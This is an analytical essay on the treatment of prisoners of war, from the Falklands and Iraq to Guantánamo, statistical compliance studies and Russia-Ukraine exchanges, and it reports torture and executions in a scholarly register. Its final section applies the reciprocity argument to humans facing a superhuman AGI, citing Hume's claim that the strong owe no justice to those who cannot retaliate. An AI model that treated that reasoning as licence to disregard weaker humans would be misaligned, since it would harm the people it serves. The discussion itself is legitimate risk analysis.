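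British doctors provide better evidence. A team under the naval surgeon Rick Jolly operated on wounded Argentines as well as British soldiers in a disused refrigeration plant at Ajax Bay, and Argentina later decorated Jolly. Treating the Argentines used scarce supplies and staff time, and the team was following established medical ethics. But Britain also had practical reasons to treat prisoners well. It wanted other garrisons to surrender, and it sent captured Argentines to carry its terms to the garrison at Goose Green. It had also based its case for the war on international law, and British reporters accompanied its troops.

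Britain followed the rules in the case of Alfredo Astiz, although many people wanted it to do otherwise. British forces captured Astiz, an Argentine naval officer, on the island of South Georgia. France and Sweden wanted to question him about the disappearance of two French nuns and a Swedish teenager in Argentina. Britain let police put their questions to him, but he refused to answer. Britain concluded that it could not extradite a prisoner of war and sent him home in June. But concern for Glover and three British journalists, whom Argentina still held, may have influenced the decision.

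Prisoners were treated well in custody, but in 1991 a former paratrooper alleged that British soldiers had shot prisoners on the battlefield after the fight for Mount Longdon. Police investigated, and prosecutors decided in 1994 not to bring charges.

### Iraqi prisoners in 1991

In January 1991 Iraq showed bruised Allied airmen on television and threatened to hold prisoners at likely bombing targets. It eventually released 21 Americans, many of whom it had beaten or tortured. The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait captured more than 80,000 Iraqis, so it could have retaliated on a large scale. Instead, it warned Iraqi leaders that they might be tried for war crimes, and it let the ICRC visit its camps.

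Retaliation would probably have achieved little, because Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had shown little concern for his conscripts. Good treatment had an obvious military use. Coalition aircraft dropped about 29 million leaflets, many of which promised food and safety to Iraqis who surrendered. Tens of thousands surrendered during the ground war, which lasted about 100 hours, although hunger and weeks of bombing had already worn them down.

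The weeks after the ceasefire are a better test of motive, because Iraq returned its American prisoners in early March and the coalition no longer needed surrenders. The coalition still held tens of thousands of Iraqis, but their treatment did not deteriorate as that of German prisoners had in the Rhine camps. This suggests that scarcity mattered a great deal in 1945, since the coalition had plenty of food and far fewer people to feed. Conviction and reputation both remain plausible explanations for the coalition's restraint, because ICRC delegates and journalists were present and the coalition included Arab governments whose opinion mattered to Washington. About 13,000 Iraqis refused to go home, but many feared Saddam's government, so their refusal is weak evidence that they were content in the camps.

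### Al-Qaeda and Taliban prisoners after 2001

The United States took a different course with its prisoners after al-Qaeda, an Islamist network based in Afghanistan, killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda members and denied prisoner-of-war status to fighters for the Taliban, who had governed Afghanistan. He ordered the armed forces to treat both groups humanely, but to follow the conventions' principles only as far as military necessity allowed. The order did not mention the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

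Officials argued that al-Qaeda was not a state and so could not join a treaty. They also argued that neither al-Qaeda nor the Taliban distinguished themselves from civilians or followed the laws of war, so their members had forfeited protection. In their view, granting prisoner-of-war status would reward fighters for breaking the rules. Peeler points out that the officials behind the decision had held such views for most of their public lives, so they may have sincerely believed that protection should depend on the enemy's conduct.

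The argument was stronger on status than on treatment. A fighter who followed no rules might not qualify as a prisoner of war, but the law still forbade his captors to torture him. The Third Geneva Convention also required a tribunal when a captive's status was in doubt, as the American command had recognised in Vietnam. Bush instead decided the status of the Taliban as a group.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state and a former general, warned in January 2002 that setting the Geneva Conventions aside would reverse more than a century of American policy and weaken the protection of American troops. In early 2003 senior lawyers from all four armed services objected to proposals for harsh interrogation. Jack Rives of the air force wrote that such methods could lead to worse treatment of Americans captured in later wars. Michael Lohr of the navy asked whether the public would think them contrary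 to the country's basic values. Rives's argument relies on diffuse reciprocity, since it concerns future enemies, while Lohr's draws on both conviction and domestic opinion.

The difference from Vietnam matches Peeler's prediction that prisoner-of-war status depends on how many Americans are at risk, because al-Qaeda and the Taliban held few American soldiers. But he developed his theory partly from these two wars, so the match is unsurprising. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 offers some further support, since the same administration recognised captured Iraqi soldiers as prisoners of war and protested when Iraqi television showed captured Americans. But those Iraqis belonged to the army of a state that had ratified the conventions, so the law could also explain their status.

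Fear of another attack gave the United States a new reason to abuse prisoners, because officials believed harsh interrogation would produce information. This belief raises *c* in the repeated game, since decent treatment now seemed to mean giving up intelligence as well as providing food and guards. The CIA held suspects in secret prisons, where neither the ICRC nor the public could see them, and subjected three men to waterboarding, a form of near-drowning. In November 2002 a prisoner named Gul Rahman died, probably of cold, after CIA personnel left him chained and half-naked in a cell in Afghanistan. The next month two Afghans died after American soldiers beat them at Bagram air base. Most of the interrogators had come to believe that one of the two dead men, a taxi driver called Dilawar, was innocent.

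In December 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved stress positions, forced nudity and dogs for interrogations at the Guantánamo Bay prison. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, after the navy's chief civilian lawyer, Alberto Mora, threatened to put his objections in writing. In late 2003 American guards at Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad, beat and sexually humiliated Iraqi captives and photographed the abuse. The administration accepted that the conventions applied in Iraq, so its decision of 2002 had not authorised the abuse. But official inquiries found that harsh methods had spread to Iraq from Guantánamo and Afghanistan.

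The Abu Ghraib photographs became public in April 2004. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnam had tortured, led the campaign for the ban. He argued that such treatment violated American values and endangered soldiers whom future enemies might capture. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that common Article 3 protected al-Qaeda prisoners. Al-Qaeda was treating its own captives no better than before, so its conduct cannot explain why the United States restored these protections.

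## What a century of data shows about prisoner abuse

Historians have written most about wars that left good records, and those wars may not be typical. Two political scientists, James Morrow and Geoffrey Wallace, therefore rated how states behaved in dozens of wars and looked for patterns. Both found that abuse by one side tends to go with abuse by the other, but showing that one causes the other is much harder.

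### How Morrow measured compliance

Morrow's data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in China, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006) describes how they collected the data, and *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) gives the main results. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy*, has the fullest figures.

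He split each war into pairs of enemies. In the First World War eleven Allied states faced four Central Powers, which makes 44 possible pairs. He dropped pairs that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and counted Portugal with Britain because its troops served under British command. Each remaining pair gives two cases, since France's treatment of Germans may differ from Germany's treatment of the French.

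Morrow then judged each state's conduct in nine areas of law, including prisoners of war, civilians, the wounded, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. He combined the seriousness and frequency of violations into four levels:

- Full compliance means that he found no violations.
- High compliance means that violations were minor, or major but infrequent.
- Low compliance means that major violations were frequent, but the state did not ignore the rule altogether.
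- Noncompliance means that major violations were so common that the rule had little effect.

Killing prisoners on the battlefield is a major violation, while housing different nationalities together is a minor one.

In the 947 cases for which Morrow had evidence, 41% of states complied fully, 32% had high compliance, 21% low, and 6% none. Conduct toward prisoners was worse than conduct in every other area he compared except the treatment of civilians. States complied best with the ban on chemical weapons. His explanation is that soldiers cannot use poison gas unless their commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can kill a man who is trying to surrender.

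In 79 of the 85 pairs with information on prisoners, at least one side broke the rules, and in 62 both did. These counts include some assumed violations, because where Morrow had evidence about only one side, he presumed that a few soldiers on the other had killed men against orders.

### How closely enemies matched each other

Across all areas of law, two enemies complied at the same level in 54% of cases and differed by more than one level in only 7%. If their conduct had been unrelated, these figures would have been about 33% and 22%. But combining areas of law makes enemies look more alike. In 79 of 102 pairs, neither side used chemical weapons, and these pairs count as matches even if neither government was thinking about the other. The two sides differed by an average of 0.64 of a level on prisoners, compared with 0.24 on chemical weapons.

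Morrow also dated first violations where he could. He estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five in six chance of breaking it within five days. That is fast enough to be retaliation, but two badly disciplined armies might also each start abusing people independently in the first week of a war. Morrow acknowledges that his estimate does not show that the second side meant to retaliate.

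He found no sign that states regularly responded to violations in one area of law by committing violations in another, for instance by bombing cities because the enemy had abused prisoners. But states that treated prisoners worse than he expected also tended to treat civilians and the wounded worse. This suggests that an army's discipline and its government's attitudes matter a good deal, whatever the enemy does.

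Morrow and Jo report that states were more likely to respond in kind to violations by individual soldiers than to those that were government policy. Retaliation may persuade a government to discipline its troops, but it is less likely to sway one that has already decided to abuse prisoners. Reciprocity therefore seems to have been weakest where captives were in the greatest danger, because government policy was also behind most of the worst abuse. When violations were policy, compliance was low or absent in 58% of cases, compared with 33% when individuals were responsible.

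### Treaties and democracies

States complied fully about as often when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty (42% of cases) as when they had not (39%). But after accounting for the area of law, the intensity of the war and other factors, Morrow found that when both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct, and full compliance was somewhat more common. If the enemy went from full compliance to none, a state's own compliance fell by about one level.

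Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better than other states, while democracies that had not ratified had the worst record. Other governments behaved much the same whether or not they had ratified. Morrow treats the democracies' record as evidence against moral restraint, since a democracy that kept a rule out of conviction should keep it without a treaty. But aerial bombing, which no treaty regulated, accounts for about a third of the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified, so his result is weaker evidence about how democracies treat prisoners.

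Compliance was also worse when only one side had ratified than when both or neither had. Morrow concludes from this that unilateral restraint "is not a good thing", but that does not follow, because a government that refuses to ratify may, like Japan, never have meant to comply, whatever its enemy did.

In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton calls Germany's treatment of Western and Soviet prisoners the clearest illustration of the argument about ratification. But Germany had settled its policy on Soviet prisoners before the invasion, so Soviet ratification would probably have saved few lives. Chilton also notes that wars within countries are now more common than wars between them, and Morrow's data include only wars between countries.

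### One-sided restraint

Morrow looked for cases in which one side complied fully while the other frequently committed major violations. He found 16, none of which concerned prisoners. In nine, the complying side had little ability to retaliate, as when North Korea faced American bombing with few aircraft. He concludes that states very rarely choose restraint when the enemy shows none.

Morrow's figures show more restraint if high compliance is counted along with full compliance. Full compliance is too strict a test for the treatment of prisoners, because an army that looked after everyone in its camps would still fail if its soldiers had shot a few men as they surrendered. In 60 cases a state faced an enemy at the worst level of compliance, and in 24 of them (40%) its own compliance was still full or high. However, some of these states could not have retaliated, and some of the ratings rest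 on Morrow's assumption about missing evidence.

The data provide only a limited test of the prediction that restraint weakens as a war ends. Morrow lists nine cases in which a state with a poor record first broke a rule after at least a year of fighting, and six of them concern prisoners. The violator was not clearly winning in any of these cases. Serbia was clearly losing in November 1915 when it forced some 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march with its retreating army over the mountains into Albania, where many died. In two other cases the violator had just captured large numbers of the enemy for the first time, so the burden of holding them may have mattered more than the danger of retaliation.

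These cases count somewhat against the prediction, but Morrow included only violations committed during the fighting, so his data exclude most of what happened in the Rhine camps.

### Wallace's study of prisoner abuse

*Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* deals only with prisoners. Wallace examined 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003, counting the campaigns of some long wars separately. He included a state only if it controlled its own policy on prisoners and had captured some enemy soldiers.

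Wallace rated each captor's abuse as high, medium or low on six measures: executions, torture, denial of legal rights, forced military service, hard labour, and poor food and housing. The overall rating is the worst of the six, so a captor that starved its prisoners is rated high even if it never tortured anyone. Britain's treatment of Argentines in 1982 is rated low, American treatment of prisoners in Korea medium, and Japanese treatment of Allied prisoners in the Second World War high. Wallace was interested in government policy and disregarded isolated crimes by soldiers, so his ratings are better suited than Morrow's to judging how governments ran their camps.

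Research assistants independently rated the cases from the same sources and agreed on about 70% of the coding decisions. If the three ratings were equally common, people guessing at random would agree about 33% of the time. The ratings therefore contain information, but with this much disagreement the study could easily miss a weak effect.

Wallace estimated a 31% chance of high-level abuse by a captor that was average in every respect. The table shows how that chance changed with each factor when the others stayed the same.

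| Factor | Chance of high-level abuse | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The captor wants to annex enemy territory | About three times as high | Strong |
| The war becomes one of attrition | About twice as high | Strong |
| The enemy's abuse is high instead of medium | More than twice as high | Strong |
| The war began after 1949 | 44% higher | Fairly strong |
| The captor is a democracy | Less than half as high | Strong |
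| Both sides hold prisoners | Lower, by about as much as for democracies | Weak |

A conqueror who wants to keep the enemy's land has reason to fear that captured soldiers will later resist his rule. Wallace told Rutgers that former soldiers had played pivotal roles in resistance movements from wartime Poland to Iraq after 2003. His article gives the example of the Katyn massacre of 1940, in which the Soviet Union killed more than 20,000 Poles, most of them officers, partly to prevent future resistance to its rule. Governments that wanted unconditional surrender or a new regime, but not territory, were not clearly more abusive, perhaps because they wanted enemy soldiers to surrender or needed enemy officers to help keep order afterwards.

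In a war of attrition, food and money run short and prisoners' labour becomes more valuable. A captor may also hope that abusing prisoners will make the war too painful for the enemy to continue.

The increase in abuse after 1949 is hard to reconcile with the view that the Geneva Conventions made captors more humane. Wallace warns that other things also changed after 1949, so the conventions may not have made abuse worse. He found no clear effect from cultural differences between enemies, although historians often blame abuse on racial or religious contempt. But his crude measure of culture sorted countries into broad civilisations, so it could not detect how much two particular enemies despised each other.

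### When both sides hold prisoners

Wallace found that high-level abuse was less likely when both sides held prisoners, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the 10% level. If holding each other's soldiers made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong slightly more than one time in ten. The result is weak evidence for deterrence rather than evidence against it, especially since the estimated effect was about as large as that of democracy.

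Deterrence would also be hard to detect with his measure. It records only whether each side captured anyone, so an enemy with ten prisoners counts the same as an enemy with a million. It also does not change during a war, so it is the same for December 1944 and May 1945, even though the United States had far more to fear from German retaliation in December.

Wallace also asked whether democracies respond differently to the danger of retaliation. When both sides held prisoners, democracies were 19 percentage points less likely than other governments to commit high-level abuse. When they did not both hold prisoners, Wallace did not detect a reliable difference. He infers that democratic leaders restrain themselves partly because voters would blame them if the enemy retaliated against captured soldiers.

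This inference is shaky. Allowing the effect of democracy to vary in this way did not explain the data significantly better than assuming it was the same in every war. The effect may have lost significance just because there were too few cases in which only one side held prisoners.

### Democracies whose enemies abuse prisoners

Even when the enemy abused prisoners, democracies were 18 percentage points less likely than other governments to commit high-level abuse. This is some of the best statistical evidence that certain captors show restraint when the enemy does not.

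Democracies did not necessarily hold back out of conviction. Wallace suggests that their leaders may have feared making things worse, because an enemy that has beaten some prisoners can still kill the rest. He cites Churchill's worry in the Second World War that British abuses could set off a "general countermassacre of prisoners". Still, about a quarter of democracies treated prisoners fairly brutally, and just under a quarter of autocracies treated them fairly well.

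Several studies have found that democracies are no less likely than other states to attack enemy civilians, and some have found them more likely to. Wallace suggests that this is because democracies tend to fight abroad, where the enemy can capture their soldiers but cannot easily reach their civilians. If he is right, fear of retaliation explains more of democracies' restraint toward prisoners than humane values do, because a government with humane values should spare civilians as well. But governments may also have attacked civilians because they thought it would help win the war, and expected less benefit from abusing prisoners.

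Wallace's book *Life and Death in Captivity* (2015) develops the same two explanations, the captor's system of government and the nature of the war.

### Why matching abuse may not be retaliation

In Wallace's study, severe abuse was more than twice as likely when the enemy abused prisoners, but this could happen without any retaliation. In a hypothetical set of 100 wars, half might be especially bitter. Suppose each side has an 80% chance of abusing prisoners in a bitter war and a 20% chance in the others, regardless of what its enemy does. A captor whose enemy abuses prisoners would then do the same 68% of the time, more than double the 32% for a captor whose enemy does not.

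Each side may also be retaliating against the other, in which case a simple comparison counts the captor's effect on the enemy as part of the enemy's effect on the captor. Morrow tried to correct for this by replacing the enemy's conduct with a prediction of it from other information, and he still found reciprocity. But the correction works only if that information is related to the captor's behaviour solely through what the enemy did, which is hard to guarantee in a war.

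The evidence that prisoners appear to fare better when both sides hold captives has a similar weakness. Armies that can capture each other's soldiers are usually more evenly matched than armies that cannot. A state that overruns a weak neighbour in a few days may have none of its own soldiers captured, and may also plan to annex the neighbour's land. Its prisoners could then suffer because of the conquest rather than because the neighbour has no captives to retaliate against. Wallace controlled for annexation plans and each country's share of the belligerents' total resources, but a country's resources are a poor guide to the balance between two armies on a particular front.

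There are also fewer independent cases than pairs. Many of the pairs come from the two world wars, and pairs from the same war are affected by the same weapons, alliances and shortages. Wallace allowed for this in his margins of error, which makes it harder for any single factor to reach statistical significance with only 79 wars.

### What voters want

If democratic leaders treat prisoners better because of their voters, it matters whether voters want humane treatment in all circumstances or only when the enemy reciprocates. In *A Clash of Norms?*, Chu (2019) tested this with survey experiments in the United States. Respondents' views on the treatment of prisoners depended on how the enemy behaved, most strongly among those who believed that the United States had a legal duty to treat prisoners humanely. They seem to have thought this duty depended on the enemy's compliance, although the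 1949 convention requires humane treatment regardless of how the enemy behaves.

Earlier experiments had found no such effect. Chu attributes this to comparison groups that received no information about the enemy and had to make their own assumptions. Suppose 50% of people would approve of abuse if the enemy abused prisoners, and 30% if it did not. Researchers tell one group that the enemy abuses prisoners and tell the other group nothing. If the second group assumes that the enemy abuses prisoners, approval will be 50% in both groups, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that the enemy's conduct makes no difference.

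Chilton (2015), in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do so too. This is less direct evidence about prisoners, because the experiment seems to be the one described in Chilton's poster *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, which asked about American air strikes on rebels sheltering in civilians' homes.

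People who have lived through war may think about the law differently. Wallace (2019), in *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?*, analysed a 1999 Red Cross survey of about 1,000 to 1,500 people in each of eleven places with recent or continuing conflicts, including Afghanistan, Bosnia and Somalia. Respondents said whether they would save a surrendering enemy who had killed someone close to them, and answered questions about torture, killing prisoners and letting prisoners contact their families.

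About a quarter of respondents had heard of the Geneva Conventions and could say roughly what they were for. They were less willing than others to accept the abuse of prisoners, but their views on attacking civilians differed little. Wallace found that they tended to give moral reasons for limiting violence more than practical ones, which suggests that some had internalized the rules. But this was not an experiment, and people who already disliked cruelty may have been more likely to learn about the conventions. Wallace accepts that it is hard to show which came first.

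In a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, Dill and Schubiger compared moral, legal and practical reasons for supporting the use of force. All three mattered, but people's preferences closely matched several core demands of international law. This is more encouraging than Chu's result, but the two are compatible, since a person can support the law in general and still want to make an exception for an enemy who breaks it.

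All these studies depend on what people say about wars they are not fighting. *Breaking Bad* adds that survey experiments may prime Americans to accept war crimes, because asking people whether they approve of an atrocity can make it seem like a legitimate option. If so, the experiments may exaggerate how willing voters are to accept the abuse of prisoners.

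## Exchange and abuse in the war in Ukraine

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, each country has captured thousands of the other's soldiers. They exchange prisoners far more often than most enemies have during a war. UN investigators have nevertheless found torture on both sides, but much more of it by Russia. This suggests that holding each other's soldiers is not enough to ensure that both sides treat prisoners fairly well.

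### How the exchanges have worked

In August 2026 a Ukrainian official told a UN meeting that exchanges had brought home more than 9,000 Ukrainians and that thousands remained in Russian captivity (The Straits Times, *Ukrainian prisoners recount torture, sexual abuse while in Russian detention*, 2026). Ukraine counted the exchange of 2 October 2025 as the 69th of the war, and at least three more followed in 2026.

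Some early exchanges were very unequal. In September 2022 Russia released 215 people, including the commanders who had defended the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol. In return it received 55 soldiers and Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician and friend of Russian President Vladimir Putin. Turkey and Saudi Arabia mediated. In January 2024 the United Arab Emirates helped end a pause of almost five months in exchanges, and 230 Ukrainians went home in return for 248 Russians.

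Later exchanges were mostly one for one. At talks in Istanbul in May 2025, the two governments agreed to release 1,000 people each, and did so within ten days. In June they agreed to exchange badly wounded and sick prisoners and soldiers aged 25 or under, and in July they promised to release another 1,200 each. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) counts more than 3,000 prisoners released between late May and August. The pace then slowed, and in November Ukraine's chief negotiator was still trying to recover the 1,200 Ukrainians promised in July.

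In June 2026 the United Arab Emirates mediated an exchange in which Russia and Ukraine each released 160 prisoners (The Moscow Times, *Russia and Ukraine Release 160 POWs Each*, 2026). In October they exchanged 270 a side at a border crossing in Belarus (The Moscow Times, *Russia and Ukraine Exchange 540 POWs*, 2026). The next month American envoys brought the two sides together in Abu Dhabi, where they agreed on a much larger exchange.

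By 2 December Russia and Ukraine were quarrelling over a prisoner exchange. Vladimir Medinsky, Russia's chief negotiator, said that Russia had sent a list of 1,175 Ukrainians and that Ukraine had picked only 117 of them. He also complained that Ukraine had sent no list of its own, and asked whether it had any Russian prisoners left, according to Kommersant's *Мединский* (2026). Ukraine's prisoner headquarters replied that it had sent its lists in advance and called the accusation a provocation, according to h.ua's *Росія заявила про готовність обміняти 1175 українських військовополонених* (2026).

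Nobody outside the talks can check either account without the lists. But man-for-man exchange is prone to this kind of dispute, because a healthy recruit captured last month counts the same as a wounded marine held since 2022. Ukraine gives priority to the badly wounded, women and civilians, according to UNN's *Украина ответила на обвинения России в якобы затягивании обмена военнопленными* (2026), so it may well have wanted different people from those Russia offered.

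### What prisoners told the UN

UN staff interview Russian prisoners in Ukrainian custody, but they interview Ukrainian prisoners after their release because Russia does not let UN staff into its prisons. Global Issues' *Ukrainian and Russian POWs tortured and ill-treated* (2022) describes the first large set of interviews, which covered 159 prisoners held by Russia and 175 held by Ukraine and included accounts of torture by both sides. Online.UA's *The Russian Federation tortures Ukrainian prisoners of war at all stages* gives figures from a UN report of October 2024. Lederer's *Over 16,000 civilians detained by Russia during the war in Ukraine* (2026) gives totals for the whole war.

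| Period | Ukrainians who reported torture or ill-treatment | Russians and foreigners in Russian service who reported it | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| UN report of October 2024 | 169 of 174 (97%) | 104 men | Online.UA |
| June to November 2025 | 185 of 187 (99%) | 77 of 137 (56%) | OHCHR |
| February 2022 to August 2026 | over 95% of 910 | about half of 873 | Lederer |

These people are not a random sample of prisoners. In its report on the war's first year, OHCHR warned against comparing its case numbers for the two sides, because it had different access to each. Russians may also be afraid to complain while Ukraine still holds them. But the shares in the second row would be equal only if 59 of the 60 men who reported no abuse by Ukraine were hiding it.

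The percentages also make the two sides look more alike than they are, because a man punched once counts the same as a man beaten for years. Most of the 187 Ukrainians had spent more than two years in captivity. They described beatings, electric shocks, suffocation, dog attacks and constant hunger, and 141 reported sexual violence. The Russians mostly described being hit with fists or plastic sticks during interrogation, transfer or short-term detention. UN monitors find that conditions in Ukraine's official camps generally comply with the law and have improved since 2022. A senior UN official said in August 2026 that Ukraine's abuses were "on a fundamentally different scale".

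Russia rejects these findings. Its deputy UN ambassador called the August meeting part of a disinformation campaign, said that Russian forces obey the law, and accused Ukraine of torturing Russian prisoners.

Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners has varied over time. Those who stayed in one prison for a long time often noticed less torture from 2024. But at a penal colony in the Donetsk region, guards left one group alone when it arrived in June 2024, then beat the groups that followed. They reportedly stopped only after they had beaten a man to death. In 2025 Russia moved many prisoners to ten other facilities, where staff frequently tortured them on arrival. OHCHR's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) covers the six months to May 2026. Nearly all the freed Ukrainians interviewed for it still described torture or ill-treatment,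 though several said that conditions had gradually improved since late 2024.

### Executions and trials

By June 2026 the UN had verified that Russian forces had executed 129 Ukrainians who had surrendered or could no longer fight, according to OHCHR's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026). Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, puts the number at 337 by the end of 2025, as NV's *Lubinets* reports. By November 2025 the UN had documented 30 such killings by Ukrainian forces, most of them in 2022 and early 2023.

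Reports of Russian forces executing captured Ukrainians rose sharply in late 2024. Reuters' *UN body reports 'alarming rise' in Russian execution of captured Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) lists 79 reported deaths in 24 incidents over about five months, or more than three per incident on average. In September 2024 a Russian officer, allegedly a deputy battalion commander, interrogated two prisoners and then shot one of them twice in the head, so fear of a false surrender cannot explain the killing. In October 2025 Ukrainian soldiers killed a badly wounded Russian as they captured him. He would have been hard to evacuate, though they may also have wanted revenge.

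Ukraine alleges that Russia executes prisoners as a deliberate policy, according to Euronews (2026). The UN has evidence that officers took part in the killings, and Rusich, a Russian paramilitary group, has publicly called for executions. These facts suggest at least that some commanders tolerate the killings, but they do not prove that Moscow ordered them.

Few killers or torturers have faced trial. In November 2025 a Ukrainian court sentenced a captured Russian soldier, Dmitry Kurashov, to life in prison for shooting a Ukrainian who had surrendered. Ukraine has been slower to punish its own people. In 2024 its prosecutors opened an investigation into torture at an unofficial detention site in the Donetsk region, but more than a year later they had identified no suspects. In Russia, torturing Ukrainian prisoners can even help a career, according to the UN Special Rapporteur Mariana Katzarova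 (cited in Stanovych, 2026, *Russia tries Ukrainian prisoners in its courts as terrorists*).

Russia has put many Ukrainian prisoners of war on trial. Russian courts and courts in occupied Ukraine convicted 359 Ukrainian military personnel in politically motivated cases in the year to August 2026, according to Мирний (2026), in *UN reports systematic torture of Ukrainians in Russian captivity and escalating repression*. Most of the charges concerned terrorism. Some prisoners told the UN that investigators had tortured them to make them confess to war crimes.

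### Access to the prisons

In July 2022 an explosion killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka, in the occupied Donetsk region. Russia blamed a Ukrainian rocket attack and Ukraine blamed Russia. The ICRC asked to see the survivors, as it is entitled to do under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but Russia did not let it in at the time. That December the ICRC announced visits to prisoners on both sides, but it has never had regular access to everyone Russia holds.

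Ukraine lets UN monitors into its official camps but has also kept prisoners in places the monitors cannot visit. In 2025, Ukraine held several Russians at a site in the Mykolaiv region for between a few weeks and seven months, and four of them said that guards beat prisoners there. Twelve others described another unofficial site, where some men were held for up to a year.

This fits the prediction that restraint weakens when a captor can hide abuse. But soldiers who have just been fighting are also more likely to be violent, and interrogators want information quickly, so some abuse soon after capture would probably occur even with monitors present. These factors are a weaker explanation for why guards beat a man after he had spent months in Mykolaiv.

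Secrecy explains less about Russia's conduct, because every exchange sends witnesses home. Prison staff wear balaclavas and do not tell prisoners where they are being held, but the Russian government must know that much of the abuse will become public. Of the 187 Ukrainians whom the UN interviewed in the second half of 2025, at least 119 described torture from that year. The balaclavas may do more to protect individual guards from prosecution than to hide the abuse, although the UN has identified 31 staff who took part in torture.

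### Why exchange does not prevent torture

A man-for-man exchange gives a captor a reason to keep prisoners alive but little reason to treat them well. Khuan Leyva Garsiya, a Ukrainian soldier captured at Azovstal, weighed 55 kg when Russia released him after 1,183 days. Russia could exchange him for one Russian whatever his condition. Some prisoners noticed better conditions between March and May 2025, and thought the prisons were preparing them for exchange. Others said guards beat them until shortly before they left.

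Russia seems to keep most of its Ukrainian prisoners alive while abusing almost all of them. By August 2026 the UN had documented 48 deaths of Ukrainian prisoners of war in Russian custody from torture, neglect or poor conditions. A later UN report gives at least 438 deaths of Ukrainians in captivity, according to UNN's *ООН задокументировала систематические пытки и убийства украинцев в российском плену* (2026). More than 9,000 prisoners have come home and thousands are still in captivity, so even 438 deaths would mean a death rate below 5%. The count is probably incomplete, and a death rate alone would make Russian captivity look much milder than it is because it leaves out the abuse of those who survive.

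Exchange also gives the two armies unequal reasons to take prisoners. In June 2024 Putin said that Russia held 6,465 Ukrainian soldiers and Ukraine held 1,348 Russians. If these figures were right, a one-for-one exchange of all the Russian prisoners would have left 5,117 Ukrainians, or 79%, in captivity. Russia would already have had enough prisoners to recover all its men, while Ukraine could have recovered one more for each additional Russian it captured.

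Ukraine's leaders have openly encouraged their troops to take prisoners for what they call the "exchange fund". In August 2024 Ukrainian forces invaded Russia's Kursk region and captured hundreds of Russians, many of them young conscripts. Within three weeks Russia had exchanged 115 Ukrainians for 115 conscripts captured there.

This difference may help explain why the UN has documented fewer executions by Ukraine. But reports of Russian executions rose just after the Kursk operation, when Ukraine had more Russians to exchange and Ukrainian prisoners should therefore have become more valuable to Russia. A few hundred captures would not have eliminated Russia's surplus of prisoners, though, and the Russian soldiers who decide whether to shoot probably think little about exchanges.

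### What restrains each government

Russia's leaders seem to value some prisoners held by Ukraine much more than others. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said he had recovered 200 fighters in return for Medvedchuk alone. The quick exchange of the Kursk conscripts also suggests that the Russian government worried about how their families would react, since it had promised not to send conscripts to the war. Most Russian soldiers have signed contracts for high pay, and their capture causes less public anger. Russia still wants these men back, and has exchanged thousands of prisoners for them.

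Ukraine has also given Russia little reason to fear that torturing Ukrainians will lead to retaliation against Russian prisoners. According to Ukrinform's *Ombudsman*, Lubinets said that videos of Russian soldiers executing Ukrainians would not affect how Ukraine treated its prisoners. The war is a poor test of whether threats can restrain a captor, because Ukraine has not seriously tried them.

Russia's territorial aims may also contribute to the abuse. Wallace found that captors who want to annex land are especially likely to abuse prisoners, and in September 2022 Russia declared four Ukrainian regions part of its territory. Convicting captured defenders as terrorists supports Russia's claim to the land and keeps some of them from fighting again. But fear of future resistance cannot be Russia's only motive, because it also tortures men whom it later sends home, where they can rejoin the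 army, as Leyva Garsiya did.

Russia may abuse Ukrainian prisoners partly because it holds them in ordinary prisons, where staff also abuse Russians. In 2021, leaked videos showed Russian inmates being tortured at a prison hospital in Saratov. But treatment of Ukrainians has sometimes improved before exchanges or after a death, which suggests that the authorities can control the guards when they want to.

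Ukraine's restraint is easier to explain by what it needs from other countries. It depends on Western weapons and money and wants to join the European Union, and a policy of torturing prisoners would put both that support and its membership at serious risk. Peeler writes for the Lieber Institute that Ukraine presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its commitment to international norms and says it expects the same from Russia. Russia has not reciprocated, but Ukraine's allies can still reward Ukraine for its restraint.

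Ukrainian officials may also believe that torture is wrong, but they have not acted on that belief everywhere. Russian prisoners are much safer in the camps that monitors visit than in places like the one in Mykolaiv.

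## What the record implies for humans facing a superhuman AGI

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist or to make people feel their resentment. He thought people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. Only compassion and kindness would keep people from taking whatever they wanted from them. In Hume's view, justice has value only because it is useful, and the strong have no use for rules that protect those who cannot retaliate. Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), notes that the equality Hume requires for justice is an ability to make others feel one's resentment.

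Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that humanity alone would protect such creatures well, because people mostly extend it to those close to them, are not obliged to act on it, and set it aside when it conflicts with their interests. Hume wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves this far above the people they called Indians, and had treated them unjustly and even inhumanely. Zagorac also cites the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that humans would be the weaker species if they met one with more advanced technology.

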